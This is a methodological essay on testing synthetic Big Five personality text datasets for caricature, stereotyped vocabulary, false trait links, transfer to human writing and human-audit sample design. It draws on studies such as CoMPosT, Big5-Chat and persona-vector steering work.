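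Sometimes a trait is hard to separate from a group of people. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* looked for the six traits of the HEXACO model, a relative of the Big Five, in the descriptions of simulated people. The researchers named the factor closest to emotionality "gendered-emotionality". Its scores correlated at 0.69 with the simulated people's answers to a HEXACO questionnaire, while the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.93 in absolute value.

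### A measure of caricature from 2023

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents a way to measure exaggeration when GPT-4 speaks for demographic groups. In their account, a caricature both sets its subject apart from others (individuation) and amplifies the features that set it apart (exaggeration). Individuation alone can be harmless, since people from different groups sometimes do have different views.

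To measure individuation, they generated 100 comments on a topic by, for example, a conservative and 100 on the same topic by "a person", then trained a classifier to tell them apart. To measure exaggeration, they added comments for which the prompt named the group but no topic. They used the words that distinguished these comments from those by "a person" to define a line from "about the topic" to "about being a conservative", and measured how closely each comment aligned with it. They rescaled the result so that the comments by "a person" score 0 and the comments with no topic score 1.

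The method also applies to traits. A dataset builder needs texts for a scenario with no trait in the prompt, texts for the trait with no scenario, and the texts in the dataset, which have both. If the trait is extraversion and the average similarities to the line are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.31, the exaggeration score is (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.7. The dataset's texts are closer to a generic portrayal of extraversion than to an ordinary response to the scenario. Individuation is less useful here, because texts written to show a trait are supposed to differ from neutral ones.

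Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas in an online forum and in interviews. In the forum, exaggeration was strongest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health. Exaggeration fell as they made the health topic more specific. A dataset builder can likewise choose specific topics, such as a question about a neighbor's broken fence, which give the generator a concrete problem to address. A prompt like "write about your weekend" gives it little to work with except the trait.

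A text with a low exaggeration score can still contain stereotypes. In the forum, comments by "a woman" had low scores, but when the prompt gave no topic, one of them praised a new vacuum cleaner. The score measures how much the group overshadows the topic, so it can miss a stereotype that fits the topic. It also uses GPT-4's own texts as the neutral baseline. If GPT-4 already writes an ordinary person as cheerful and outgoing, its extraverts will seem less exaggerated than they are.

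### Can a few words predict the label?

The easiest test for a stereotyped vocabulary is to train a simple classifier on very few words. The researcher finds the twenty words that best separate the two poles in the training texts, then predicts the labels of the held-out texts from those words alone. Suppose this gives 88% accuracy, while a classifier that uses the whole text gives 92% and guessing gives 50%. The twenty words then account for 38 of the 42 points that the full classifier gains over guessing. Both poles should cover the same scenarios, or the twenty words will mostly reflect topics.

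A high result needs a comparison, because vocabulary also reveals something about personality in human writing. The best comparison is the same test on human texts from a similar genre that observers have labeled for the trait. If a test using twenty words is 65% accurate on the human texts and 88% accurate on the generated ones, the generator has made the trait far easier to spot than it usually is.

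The texts that the small classifier gets wrong are worth reading. Some will be mislabeled, but others will show the trait in an unusual way, as Marek's message does. If human raters confirm their labels, these unusual texts are among the most valuable in the dataset.

The second test repeats the first with the trait words removed. These should include the trait's name and synonyms, the adjectives in the prompt and phrases from questionnaires. Such words often leak into the generated texts. In Molchanova and colleagues' study, 16% of the linguistic patterns in the generated texts came from the prompts, and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes stated its assigned personality outright although the prompt told it not to. The researchers masked or removed these statements. Personas in *The Personality Trap* repeated the questionnaire almost word for word. One "rarely stays in the background during social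 occasions", where the question was whether the person tends to keep in the background on social occasions.

It helps to run two tests with the words removed. If the researcher removes them only from the test texts, a fall in accuracy shows how much the classifier relied on them. If the researcher also removes them from the training texts and retrains the classifier, the new accuracy shows how much other evidence the texts contain. The researcher should delete the words rather than replace them with blanks, because a classifier can learn that texts with many blanks are the extreme ones.

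Passing this test is weak evidence that a dataset is free of stereotyped texts. The angry refusal to help with a colleague's report contained no word for disagreeableness, so the test would leave it unchanged, and a classifier would keep its high accuracy on a dataset full of such refusals. A classifier that loses one set of clues may also start using another. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, the classifier relied on personality and sentiment after the length and readability features were removed.

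### Comparing variance and correlations with human data

Exaggeration and uniformity can cancel each other out in an overall figure, so the researcher has to measure variation within each label. Suppose that a judge scores extraversion from 0 to 100. A set of human texts averages 50 with a standard deviation of 18 and roughly follows a bell curve, and "high" means above the median. The generated texts average 85 for the high label and 15 for the low one:

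| | Human texts | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the high texts | 64 | 85 |
| Standard deviation within the high texts | 11 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of all texts | 18 | 35 |

In the generated texts, the two labels are far apart (exaggeration), and the texts within each label are too similar (uniformity). The bottom row alone would suggest that the generated texts are twice as varied as the human ones. The cinematic personas in de Winter and colleagues' study illustrate how caricature can produce a large overall spread.

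The same judge should score both sets, and the texts should match in genre and length. Even then, part of the difference may come from the judge. Many human texts contain little evidence of the writer's extraversion, so a judge will score them near the middle however extraverted the writer is. Having human raters score a sample from each set helps show whether middling scores come from a lack of evidence in the texts or from the judge avoiding extreme scores.

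Finding false links between traits requires the judge to score every text on all five traits, including those the prompt didn't mention. If texts written for high extraversion score 20 points lower on conscientiousness than those written for low extraversion, the generator has added a link. The researcher can compare it with the human correlation, but only using data of the same kind, since correlations between the Big Five differ depending on whether people rate themselves or others. Correlating the ten trait correlations in the synthetic data with the ten in the human data, as Carpi and De Vincenzo did, gives a quick summary, but it can't detect correlations that have the right pattern but the wrong size. The result would be 1 even if every synthetic correlation were double the human one.

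The simplest test for demographic stereotypes uses the design of *The Personality Trap*. The researcher prompts the generator for a trait without specifying gender, age or background, then counts what it fills in for each pole of the trait. If the prompts specify a persona, each persona should appear equally often with both poles. The researcher can also swap a detail in a finished text, such as "my husband" for "my wife", and check whether the judge or classifier changes its answer. If it does, the model that assigns the labels also associates that detail with the trait.

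### Who decides what is counter-stereotypical?

Another remedy is to add texts that show the trait without its usual signs, or the usual signs without the trait. For extraversion, these could include a quiet host like Marek and a loud, joking writer who dreads meeting people. The researcher should report accuracy on these texts separately, because overall accuracy can hide poor results on them. A judge that labels 92% of 900 typical texts correctly but only 40% of 100 unusual ones still gets 86.8% overall.

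Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) used this kind of design in *The Personalization Mirage* to study what models make up about users. They wrote 50 personas that fit common associations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, 50 that defied them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and 50 neutral ones. Twelve models received three facts about each persona and did tasks such as describing the person's apartment. A judge that agreed closely with a human annotator classified 44.8% of the models' claims about the stereotypical personas as unsupported, compared with 37.0% for the counter-stereotypical ones. The rate was higher for the stereotypical personas in all twelve models.

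A builder who tests a model only with typical characters will therefore get different results than one who also includes atypical characters. The finding also suggests that generators add more unrequested detail when a character fits a familiar type, which can introduce false links into a dataset.

But a model had written 72 of the 150 personas, which points to a difficulty with the remedy. A model that writes the unusual texts also determines what counts as unusual. The male kindergarten teacher departs from one stereotype, but his hobby, powerlifting, is stereotypically male. A model asked for an unusual introvert may repeatedly produce a shy person who is lively on stage, until that becomes a stereotype as well. People like Marek won't appear if the model has no particular association with them.

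People are a better source of texts that defy the stereotype than the generator is. They can write texts based on someone who surprised them, or the researcher can search human writing for texts that the twenty-word classifier and human raters label differently. In either case, blind raters have to confirm the label. If none of them sees the trait, the text is mislabeled, and a judge shouldn't lose points for disagreeing with the label.

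### When typical examples are good enough

Some uses, such as training a chatbot toward one pole of a trait, need strong, typical examples. Obvious cases also help to explain a rating scale to new annotators and to screen out poor judges, since a judge that can't recognize the life of the party won't do better with a less obvious character like Marek. Molchanova and colleagues recommend asking only for high or low levels, because most of the models they tested struggled with finer distinctions.

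This defense works for exaggeration and, less well, for uniformity. A chatbot trained on examples of loud extraverts may be louder than the researcher wanted, but the researcher can reduce the effect. If all the examples are about parties, the chatbot may be sociable only when the conversation is about parties, which is harder to correct.

Turning the effect down doesn't correct a false link, because it weakens the trait along with the unwanted association. If the people in the high-psychoticism examples are also overwhelmingly nonbinary, the contrast between the high and low examples contains both differences. A typical example is safe to use only if its typical features belong to the trait, so even a deliberately exaggerated dataset needs the checks on correlations and demographic groups.

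The defense also fails when the dataset has to represent ordinary people, most of whom are closer to Marek than to the generator's extraverts. The builder may know that the texts are deliberately extreme, but someone who downloads them later sees only the label "high extraversion". With a label such as "strong, typical expression of high extraversion", that person would at least know what the texts are good for.

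## Testing the dataset against text written by people

A transfer test directly checks whether a classifier trained on the dataset will work on people's writing, which a researcher may still not know after removing mislabeled texts and checking for stereotypes. The researcher trains one classifier on generated texts and another on human texts, then tests each on both kinds.

### Reading the four results

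Suppose that a researcher has a set of generated texts and a set of human texts, the latter with observer labels for extraversion. Half of each set is high and half is low, so guessing would give 50%:

| | Tested on generated texts | Tested on human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on generated texts | 92% | 62% |
| Trained on human texts | 71% | 68% |

The accuracy of the classifier trained on generated texts falls from 92% to 62% on human texts because the human texts are harder. Even the classifier trained on human texts gets only 68% of them right. That is 18 points better than guessing, and the classifier trained on generated texts is 12 points better. The useful comparison is down a column, where both classifiers are tested on the same texts.

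In the left column, the classifier trained on human texts reaches 71%, so the generated texts contain some of the signs of extraversion that people use. The remaining 21 points come from signs that this classifier didn't learn. Some of these may be real but too rare in the human training set for it to learn, and others may be patterns specific to the generator. Reading the texts on which the two classifiers disagree can help tell them apart.

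If a classifier trained on human texts does well on generated ones, but one trained on generated texts does poorly on human ones, the generated texts probably contain the human signs along with stronger artificial ones. A classifier that relies on the artificial signs will misjudge writers like Marek. If both classifiers do well on their own kind of text but poorly on the other, the two sets differ either in how the trait appears or in how it was defined. If the classifier trained on human texts can't predict the human labels either, readers can conclude little about the generated dataset from the right column, because the human texts may contain nothing for a classifier to learn.

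The comparison is only fair if the generated and human sets match in genre, length and the definition of "high". The researcher should train on equal numbers of texts to compare quality, and also on all available texts to see which set is more useful in practice. All texts by one person must be on the same side of the train-test split, and the test set must exclude any human texts given to the generator as examples.

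A classifier trained on extreme texts can also fail just because its cutoff is wrong. If it gives human texts scores between 15 and 45 out of 100, it will label them all low and get 50% right, even if the extraverts have the highest scores. The researcher can check this by computing how often a randomly chosen high text scores above a randomly chosen low one. If that figure is high, a few labeled human texts, kept separate from the test set, are enough to set a better cutoff.

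### A transfer study in Arabic and English

*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* reports all four results, plus a third kind of training that mixes the two sources. Its personality texts are in Arabic, 1,335 by people and 3,000 by six models. The figures are average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Personality, Arabic | Tested on generated texts | Tested on human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on generated texts | 0.83 | 0.51 |
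| Trained on human texts | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Trained on both | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Models trained on generated texts did at least as well on human texts as models trained on human texts. The score rose modestly, from 0.45 with human training texts to 0.51 with generated ones (the standard deviations over five splits of the data were 0.04 and 0.03). Training on both raised it much more, to 0.66, which supports adding generated texts when human ones are scarce. The study attributes the gain to the shortage of Arabic data rather than to anything about personality, and cites a similar result for emotion in Arabic.

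Part of the gain could come from the additional Arabic text, regardless of its labels. Repeating the mixed training with the generated texts' labels shuffled would test this. A separate classifier distinguished the human Arabic texts from the generated ones with an F1 of 0.95, so a classifier trained on both might learn different rules for each. Its results on the two sources should therefore always be reported separately, as they are here.

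Whether an F1 of 0.45 or 0.66 is good depends on how common the traits are in the human texts. A classifier that assigned a trait to every text would get an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of texts that have the trait. That is 0.46 if 30% of them have it and 0.67 if half do. For the generated texts, *p* is presumably 20%, because each was written for one of the five traits, so this baseline is 0.33. The 0.83 on those texts is well above it, but the human results can't be compared with their baseline without knowing *p* for the human texts.

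Results for individual models show why success on generated texts is a poor guide. When the classifier was trained on generated texts, it scored highest on Gemini's, at 0.86. When it was trained on human texts, it scored 0.42 on Gemini's, lower than on those from Mistral (0.53), GPT-4o and Jais (both 0.50). Gemini's texts seem to express the traits consistently, but less in the way people do. The Arabic dataset is too small for firm conclusions about individual models, according to the study.

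The emotion results, all in English, are quite different. Classifiers scored 0.77 on held-out texts from the source they were trained on, whether human or generated, but only 0.18 when trained on human texts and tested on generated ones, and 0.21 in the other direction. A high held-out score therefore doesn't show that a classifier will work on texts from another source. Training on both sources gave 0.71 on human texts, which is worse than training on human texts alone.

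The study concludes that models express emotion differently from people, but its design allows other explanations. The generator was not allowed to name the emotion or use synonyms for it, while people were free to write that they were sad. The human texts also came from four collections, and irony and sarcasm each had their own, so a classifier could have learned to recognize the collection instead of the emotion.

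The emotion and personality scores are not comparable, so they are not evidence that personality transfers better than emotion. The emotion classifier chose one of ten labels, while the personality classifier made five yes-or-no decisions, in another language and with far less data.

### How the Big5-Chat dialogues were made

*Big5-Chat* aims to avoid the usual weakness of prompted text by having its generator learn from human writing. It contains 100,000 short dialogues, which its creators made in four steps:

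1. They took 846,304 Facebook posts that came with Big Five scores. For each trait, they called the top third of scores high and the bottom third low.
2. They trained five copies of Llama 3 8B, one per trait, to complete posts. Each copy received the trait, the level and the first five words of a post, and learned to produce the rest. One post in the paper begins "who's got time to eat?" and continues "I'll just have a can of frosting."
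3. They took 10,000 scenarios from SODA, a collection of everyday conversations written by GPT-3.5, and kept one speaker's line from each.
4. They had Llama 3 70B write the other speaker's reply while the small model for the trait influenced its choice of words. At each step, both models scored every possible next word, and the system picked the word with the highest total after halving the small model's score.

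The 100,000 dialogues consist of ten replies to each scenario, one for each pole of each trait. They are only indirectly grounded in human writing, because one model wrote the scenarios and a second, much larger model supplied most of the wording. One reply sounds quite unlike the human-written example about a can of frosting. In that dialogue, a man named Sharif has just helped a friend, and the highly conscientious friend answers, "Let's review what happened and see what we can learn from it."

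To check the generator, the researchers trained a classifier on the Facebook posts. It identified high and low levels in held-out posts with 93.8% accuracy. They then had the small models complete 1,000 posts from the test set. The classifier detected the requested level in 80.4% of the completions, compared with 59.2% when GPT-4o-mini was prompted to do the same task.

The 93.8% describes the classifier, and the 80.4% describes the small models writing Facebook posts without Llama 3 70B, so neither figure was measured on the dialogues. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini also favors the small models, because they and the classifier were trained on the same posts. GPT-4o-mini reached 78.5%, close to the small models' 80.4%, when it wrote a whole post on the original topic instead of continuing someone else's first five words.

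### Where the Facebook labels came from

An accuracy of 93.8% is surprisingly high for a single post. Novikov and colleagues consider correlations between predicted and self-reported scores credible up to about 0.45. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 gives an accuracy of about 65% when "high" means above the median, and about 70% when the middle third is left out. An accuracy of 93.8% would require a correlation of about 0.98 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

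The trait labels in *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which *Big5-Chat* cites as the source of the posts, are a model's estimates. *Big5-Chat* describes the labels as the trait scores of the posts' authors, which suggests that the authors filled in questionnaires. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues also trained models to write text for given trait scores, and they needed labeled messages to do so. Big Five scores belong to people, not individual messages, so they first trained a separate model to predict people's questionnaire scores from the topics in their collected writing. They then applied it to one message at a time to produce the labels. Their tweets came with no information about the authors, so these labels can't be questionnaire scores.

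The two projects may not have used the same data. *Big5-Chat* calls its source PsychGenerator, a name that also appears in a figure caption in *PsychAdapter*. But Vu and colleagues describe 500,000 tweets and 681,288 blog posts, while *Big5-Chat* describes Facebook posts by users with a median age of 22. The bloggers were 13 to 17, 23 to 27 or 33 to 47 years old, so none was 22. *Big5-Chat* may have used a separate collection with real questionnaire scores.

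If the classifier's training labels were also estimated from the text, it learned to reproduce another model's output. This would explain the 93.8%, since a large classifier can learn to imitate a simpler model that counts topics. The 80.4% would then mean that the small models wrote about the topics this simpler model associates with each trait. Another possible explanation for the 93.8% is that the same people's posts appear in both the training and test data, and the classifier partly recognizes who wrote them.

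Anyone with the posts and author identifiers could find out whether the scores came from questionnaires or a model's estimates by comparing the scores on several posts by one person. Questionnaire scores would be the same on every post, while estimated scores would vary. This is worth checking before any transfer test, because a test on human texts with model-estimated labels measures only whether two models agree.

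### Why classifiers do poorly on Essays

*Big5-Chat* also tries its classifier on the Essays dataset, whose labels are self-reports. The three planned experiments were training only on Essays, training on Essays and the Facebook posts together, and testing the original classifier on Essays without further training. The last is the closest to a transfer test, but the appendix describing the experiments gives no separate figure for it.

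The result of the combined training is hard to interpret. According to the appendix, the training didn't improve accuracy on Essays, and accuracy on the Facebook test set "remained unchanged, fluctuating between 54% and 58%". That contradicts the 93.8% reported for the same test set. The quoted range may have been meant for Essays, in which case the original classifier probably also scored in the fifties there. But this is a guess, so the figure isn't reliable enough to cite as a transfer result.

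The remaining result is clear. A classifier trained and tested only on Essays reached 50 to 60%, where guessing gives about 50%. The researchers concluded that Essays is poorly suited to this type of classifier and doesn't reflect how well their own classifier generalizes. The low score has several possible explanations, and each can be tested:

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The essays are too long. RoBERTa, the model behind the classifier, reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and the average essay is longer. | Cut the essays into pieces the length of a post and average the predictions. |
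| The topics differ. Students wrote down passing thoughts, while Facebook users reported news and reactions. | Test on human posts and essays by the same people. |
| The self-reports are noisy, and a median split puts nearly identical students on opposite sides. | Leave out the middle third, or have blind raters label the essays. |
| One text contains little evidence of its author's usual behavior. | Combine several texts per person and see whether accuracy rises. |

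The first two explanations matter more for the classifier trained on posts. The others also apply to a classifier trained on Essays alone. Many of these problems probably contribute at once. Holleran and Mehl's raters judged similar writing fairly accurately, so such texts contain some evidence of personality, but the Essays classifier had only about 2,000 examples from which to learn to detect it.

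By the earlier calculation, the realistic limit on accuracy for a median split is only about 65%. A dataset whose classifier scores 58% on Essays could therefore be more than halfway from guessing to that limit. If the researcher holds out a tenth of the essays for testing, about 247, the margin of error is roughly six points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish 54% from 58%.

A low score on Essays is therefore a problem for a generated dataset only if a classifier trained on human texts does clearly better on the same essays, or if scores stay low on human texts in which blind raters agree about the trait. The second test suits a dataset of short dialogues better, because it can use messages of similar length and label them by what readers see in them.

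### Human ratings of generated text

Asking people about the generated texts is easier than finding labeled human ones, but it answers a different question. For *Big5-Chat*, two graduate students familiar with the Big Five compared 200 of its replies with replies that Llama 3 70B had written from a simple prompt naming the trait and level. They didn't know which system had written which reply:

| | Big5-Chat better | Equal | Big5-Chat worse | Kappa between the students |
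|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses the trait and level | 50.3% | 39.8% | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| Realistic in the dialogue | 47.8% | 42.3% | 10.0% | 0.55 |

These are good results for the method, and the students agreed moderately well. But the students compared two replies for a known trait, so the results don't show how many replies expressed their labeled trait. "Equal" could mean that both replies expressed the trait or that neither did. A reply could also win on expressiveness because it exaggerated the trait, although the win on realism makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

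The students' judgments also differed from the classifier's. In a second comparison, they looked at how Facebook posts on the same topics expressed the traits, and preferred the small models' posts to a prompted model's by 66.5% to 14.3%. The classifier's accuracy was almost the same for both, at 80.4% for the small models and 78.2 to 78.5% for the prompted ones.

Vu and colleagues used raters with more training. Two psychologists with doctorates read three groups of five generated texts, written for a low, neutral and high level of one trait, and matched each group to its level. They were right 87.3% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%, and 91.0% when every text began with "I like to". Their weighted kappa, which treats confusing adjacent levels as less serious than confusing high with low, was 0.76 over both versions. The journal version, *PsychAdapter* (2026), also reports the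 87.3% figure.

The task was easier than labeling a single text. The psychologists had five texts per level and could compare the three groups, and the high and low levels were three standard deviations from the mean. Only about one person in 740 scores that high on a trait. Using several texts was sensible, since earlier research had found that it takes more than one message to express a personality. But the result doesn't mean that 87.3% of the individual texts were labeled correctly.

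Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same matching with 93.5% accuracy, compared with an average of 89.2% for the psychologists across both versions of the task. Only Claude rated the texts on five levels instead of three, and its accuracy was 73 to 77% for the main model. Claude may have outperformed the experts by reading more carefully or by picking up cues that human readers don't associate with the trait, and we can't tell which from ratings of generated text.

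### Testing judges on both kinds of text

A dataset meant for comparing judges needs a slightly different transfer test. It doesn't matter much if every judge scores lower on human texts, as long as the best judge on the generated texts is also the best on the human ones. Suppose three judges label both sets, and observer labels serve as the reference for the human texts:

| | Generated texts | Human texts |
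|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 96% | 66% |
| Judge B | 93% | 75% |
| Judge C | 89% | 72% |

A researcher who relied on the generated texts would choose Judge A, the worst of the three at judging text written by people. This could happen if Judge A looks for typical signs of the trait and the other two give more weight to context. The differences could be due to chance unless the judges are tested on enough texts, and three judges are too few to show a general pattern. With ten or more judges of varying quality, the researcher can check whether the rankings on generated and human-written texts broadly agree.

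If they don't, the generated texts are useful only for screening out poor judges, and the final choice should rest on the human texts.

### A control that should fail

A good result is easier to interpret when a dataset that should fail has gone through the same tests. Star signs make suitable labels for such a dataset, because language models can describe what people associate with each sign, and there is no good reason to expect the signs to predict how people write.

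A researcher could ask the generator for messages from a typical Leo, supposedly bold and fond of attention, and a typical Virgo, supposedly reserved and orderly. The judge would probably confirm most of the labels, and a classifier would separate the held-out texts easily. Human raters who know the stereotypes would agree with the labels. None of these results would be evidence that Leos and Virgos write differently, so similar results for extraversion can't show that the texts resemble extraverts' writing.

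The star-sign classifier should do no better than guessing on texts by people whose birthdays are known, except for the few writers who mention their sign or try to live up to it. If it does clearly better, the test has a flaw, such as the same texts appearing in both training and testing. The extraversion classifier has to beat guessing by a clear margin on human-written texts labeled for extraversion.

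The researcher can also run the star-sign classifier on the extraversion test, counting "Leo" as high and "Virgo" as low. It may do fairly well, because the stereotype of a Leo overlaps with extraversion. If it gets 61% of the human texts right and the extraversion classifier gets 62%, the definitions and filtering in the trait dataset have added almost nothing beyond the star-sign stereotype. If the scores are 54% and 62%, the trait dataset has contributed something that the stereotype lacks, and the researcher can look for it in the texts that only the extraversion classifier got right.

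## Designing the human audit sample

A classifier can do well on human writing even if some of its training labels are wrong, so a transfer test doesn't measure how many of a dataset's labels are correct. Measuring that requires an audit sample, a random sample of the generated texts that people rate without seeing the assigned labels or the judge's labels. Their ratings provide estimates of the share of texts that match their assigned label and of the judge's false acceptance rate.

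### Drawing and rating the texts

For a Big Five dataset with texts for both poles of each trait, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before anyone rates a text, write down the question and the rule for answering it. For example: "What share of the texts show their assigned label, according to at least two of three raters?"
2. Sort all the generated texts, including those the filter rejected, by trait, pole and judge score. Three bands of scores are enough: scores that support the assigned label, scores in the middle and scores that contradict the label. This makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 groups.
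3. Draw texts at random from each group. Ten per group would make 300.
4. Remove the labels, scores and prompts, and shuffle the texts.
5. Ask about the trait without revealing the pole. For extraversion, the question could be: "Judging only from this text, is the writer more outgoing than most people, more reserved than most people, about average, or is it hard to tell?"
6. Have at least three people rate each text without discussing it.
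7. Calculate how well the raters agree with each other, and only then compare their answers with the judge's.

Shuffling is especially important for datasets with matched pairs. A rater who reads a generous reply and then a stingy reply to the same request can guess which label each was written to fit. Auditing only one text from each pair avoids this.

The answers "about average" and "hard to tell" both count against a label of "high", but they indicate different problems. The message "Platform 2, leaves at 9:40" is hard to rate because it contains no evidence about extraversion, so the researcher needs a situation that brings the trait out. A message whose writer enjoys an hour with two friends and is then glad to go home suggests average extraversion, so the researcher needs a clearer specification. Without these two options, raters have to guess, and some guesses will match the label.

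The reason for including rejected and middling texts is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that a generator writes 1,000 texts for high extraversion, the filter keeps those that score above 70, and raters read 100 texts from the three bands:

| Judge score | All texts | Texts rated | Label confirmed | Estimated good texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70 (kept) | 700 | 40 | 36 (90%) | 630 |
| 30 to 70 | 200 | 30 | 15 (50%) | 100 |
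| Below 30 | 100 | 30 | 3 (10%) | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 54 | 740 |

The raters confirmed 54 of the 100 labels, but 54% isn't an estimate for the dataset, because low-scoring texts make up a much larger share of the sample. Applying each band's percentage to all the texts in that band gives 740 good texts, or 74%. A sample of only kept texts would have shown that about 10% of the kept labels are wrong. Adding the other two rows also shows that the judge passed 70 of about 260 bad texts, a false acceptance rate of 27%, and discarded 110 of about 740 good ones.

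### How many texts to rate

Any percentage from a sample is uncertain, and a 95% interval gives the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice here because it still works when the sample is small or nearly every label is confirmed. If raters confirm a share *p* of *n* texts drawn at random, and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

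The interval runs from 77% to 91% when auditors confirm 85 of 100 labels, and from 60% to 98% when they confirm 9 of 10. For the smaller sample, the formula in many introductory textbooks, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 71% to 109%, although the share of correct labels can't exceed 100%.

The error rate is still uncertain when raters find no errors. If 3% of a dataset's labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no wrong labels about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). Finding no errors in 100 texts is therefore consistent with an error rate of about 3%, and finding none in ten texts is consistent with a rate of about 26%.

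This is a problem for Big Five datasets because they have ten poles. An audit of 100 texts sounds substantial, but it contains only ten per pole. These are the intervals if raters confirm 90% of the labels:

| Texts per pole | 95% interval for one pole | Texts for ten poles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 100 |
| 20 | 70–97% | 200 |
| 50 | 79–96% | 500 |
| 100 | 83–94% | 1,000 |

With ten texts per pole, differences between poles are mostly luck. Even if 90% of the labels are correct at all ten poles, there is about an even chance that at least one pole gets 7 or fewer out of 10, and the researcher may then try to fix a prompt that works. A pole where only 70% of the labels are correct has about a one in seven chance of getting 9 or 10 out of 10. An audit of 100 texts is enough for an overall figure, but a claim about each pole needs at least 50 texts per pole.

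A researcher with limited time could start with 20 texts per pole, then rate more texts for the poles that did worst. The researcher should analyze the new texts separately as well as together with the old ones, because the poles that did worst in the first round are probably better than those results indicate.

The false acceptance rate is harder to estimate than the overall share of correct labels, because it depends on the few bad texts that the judge passed. In the example with 1,000 texts, the raters found 4 bad texts among the 40 kept texts they checked. That is 10%, with an interval of 4% to 23%, so the filter may have passed between 28 and 161 bad texts. Even if the other two rows were exactly right, the false acceptance rate could be between 13% and 46%. If the audit is mainly meant to test the judge, most of the ratings should go to kept texts.

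Adding raters doesn't make up for having too few texts. If three people each rate the same 100 texts, their 300 ratings make each observer label more reliable, but the sample still represents the dataset only as well as 100 texts can. The confidence interval should therefore be calculated from the number of texts, not the number of ratings. Similarly, ten texts from one prompt probably share its faults, so it is better to draw them from ten different prompts.

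### What raters saw in four published audits

Published audits often test something easier than the accuracy of a dataset's labels. Several come from work on steering, in which researchers find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, then add it while the model writes. *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced a widely used version of this method, in which a model judge scores how strongly the output shows the trait. The paper also collected human ratings to check the judge.

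Four later studies in the same line of work did the same. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined how early in a model's training such directions form. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the parts of a model that produce them. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, added and subtracted directions for the ten poles of the Big Five. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, used several directions for each persona, such as "frustrated" or "refuses to answer". The judge was GPT-4.1-mini in all four:

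| Study | What the raters saw | Raters | Match with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Pairs of texts, one scored below 20 and one above 70 | 2, who rated 120 and 190 pairs | 91% for each rater |
| Izawa and colleagues | 60 pairs of texts, one scored 10 to 30 and one above 80 | 3 | 92.8% on average |
| Feng and colleagues | 200 single responses at four steering strengths | 3 | Correlation of 0.91 on average |
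| Malik and ElSherief | 120 single responses at various steering strengths | 2 | Correlations of 0.79 and 0.78 |

These are good results, but the raters in each study saw texts chosen to differ widely in how strongly they showed the trait. A dataset filter has to judge everything the generator writes, including many texts that show the trait only moderately.

### Why extreme pairs produce high agreement

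In a pairwise test, raters choose which of two texts shows more of the trait. If the judge scored one text 15 and the other 75, raters will disagree with its ordering only if at least one of those scores is badly wrong.

Suppose that people's ratings differ from the judge's scores by a random error with a standard deviation of 30 points out of 100, which would make it a poor judge. People would still agree with it on 92% of pairs 60 points apart, but on only 59% of pairs 10 points apart, where guessing would give 50%. Of the texts the judge scored 75, people would rate about one in five below the midpoint of the scale. A judge could therefore agree with people on 91 to 93% of extreme pairs and still pass many wrong labels when used as a filter. The actual judge may be much better than this one, but its agreement with people on extreme pairs isn't enough to establish that.

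Comparing two texts also can't show that either expresses the trait. A rater who has to choose the more humorous one will pick a text with a single faint joke if the other has none. The test can't detect a generator that substitutes contempt for low agreeableness either, since almost anyone would judge a contemptuous text less agreeable than a kind one.

Izawa and colleagues sensibly randomized the order of the pairs and which text appeared on the left. For the trait test, they used only texts that the judge had scored at least 80 for coherence. Without that filter, raters could have picked the strongly steered text because it was garbled. But each of the six personas had only ten pairs, so the result for any one persona is very uncertain. There were 18 results, one for each rater and persona, and half of them were 9 out of 10, which has an interval of 60 to 98%. All three raters had a perfect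 score for "passionate", but that still rests on only ten pairs.

Agreement also varied by trait in the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues. The two raters matched the judge on 93% and 97% of the pairs for evil, but on 87% and 86% for humor. Humor made up nearly half of the second rater's pairs. If all four traits had counted equally, this rater's overall agreement would have been about 93% instead of 91%. A pooled figure depends on how many texts each trait contributes, which is another reason to report results by trait.

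These audits show that the judge's scores run in the right direction and that people can usually see a difference between texts whose scores are far apart. That is much of what a steering study needs, since it compares averages over many responses before and after a strong intervention. But a dataset needs correct individual labels, and many of the doubtful ones are on texts with middling scores, which the audited pairs didn't include.

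### Why a wide range of strengths raises correlations

Feng and colleagues had people rate single responses, which is closer to a dataset audit. For each of the ten poles, they took five questions and generated an answer at each of four steering strengths, from suppressing the trait to adding it at double strength. Three experts rated the 200 answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the steering strength or anyone else's ratings. The judge's ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.88 to 0.94 across poles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same answers and did equally well, with an average correlation of 0.91.

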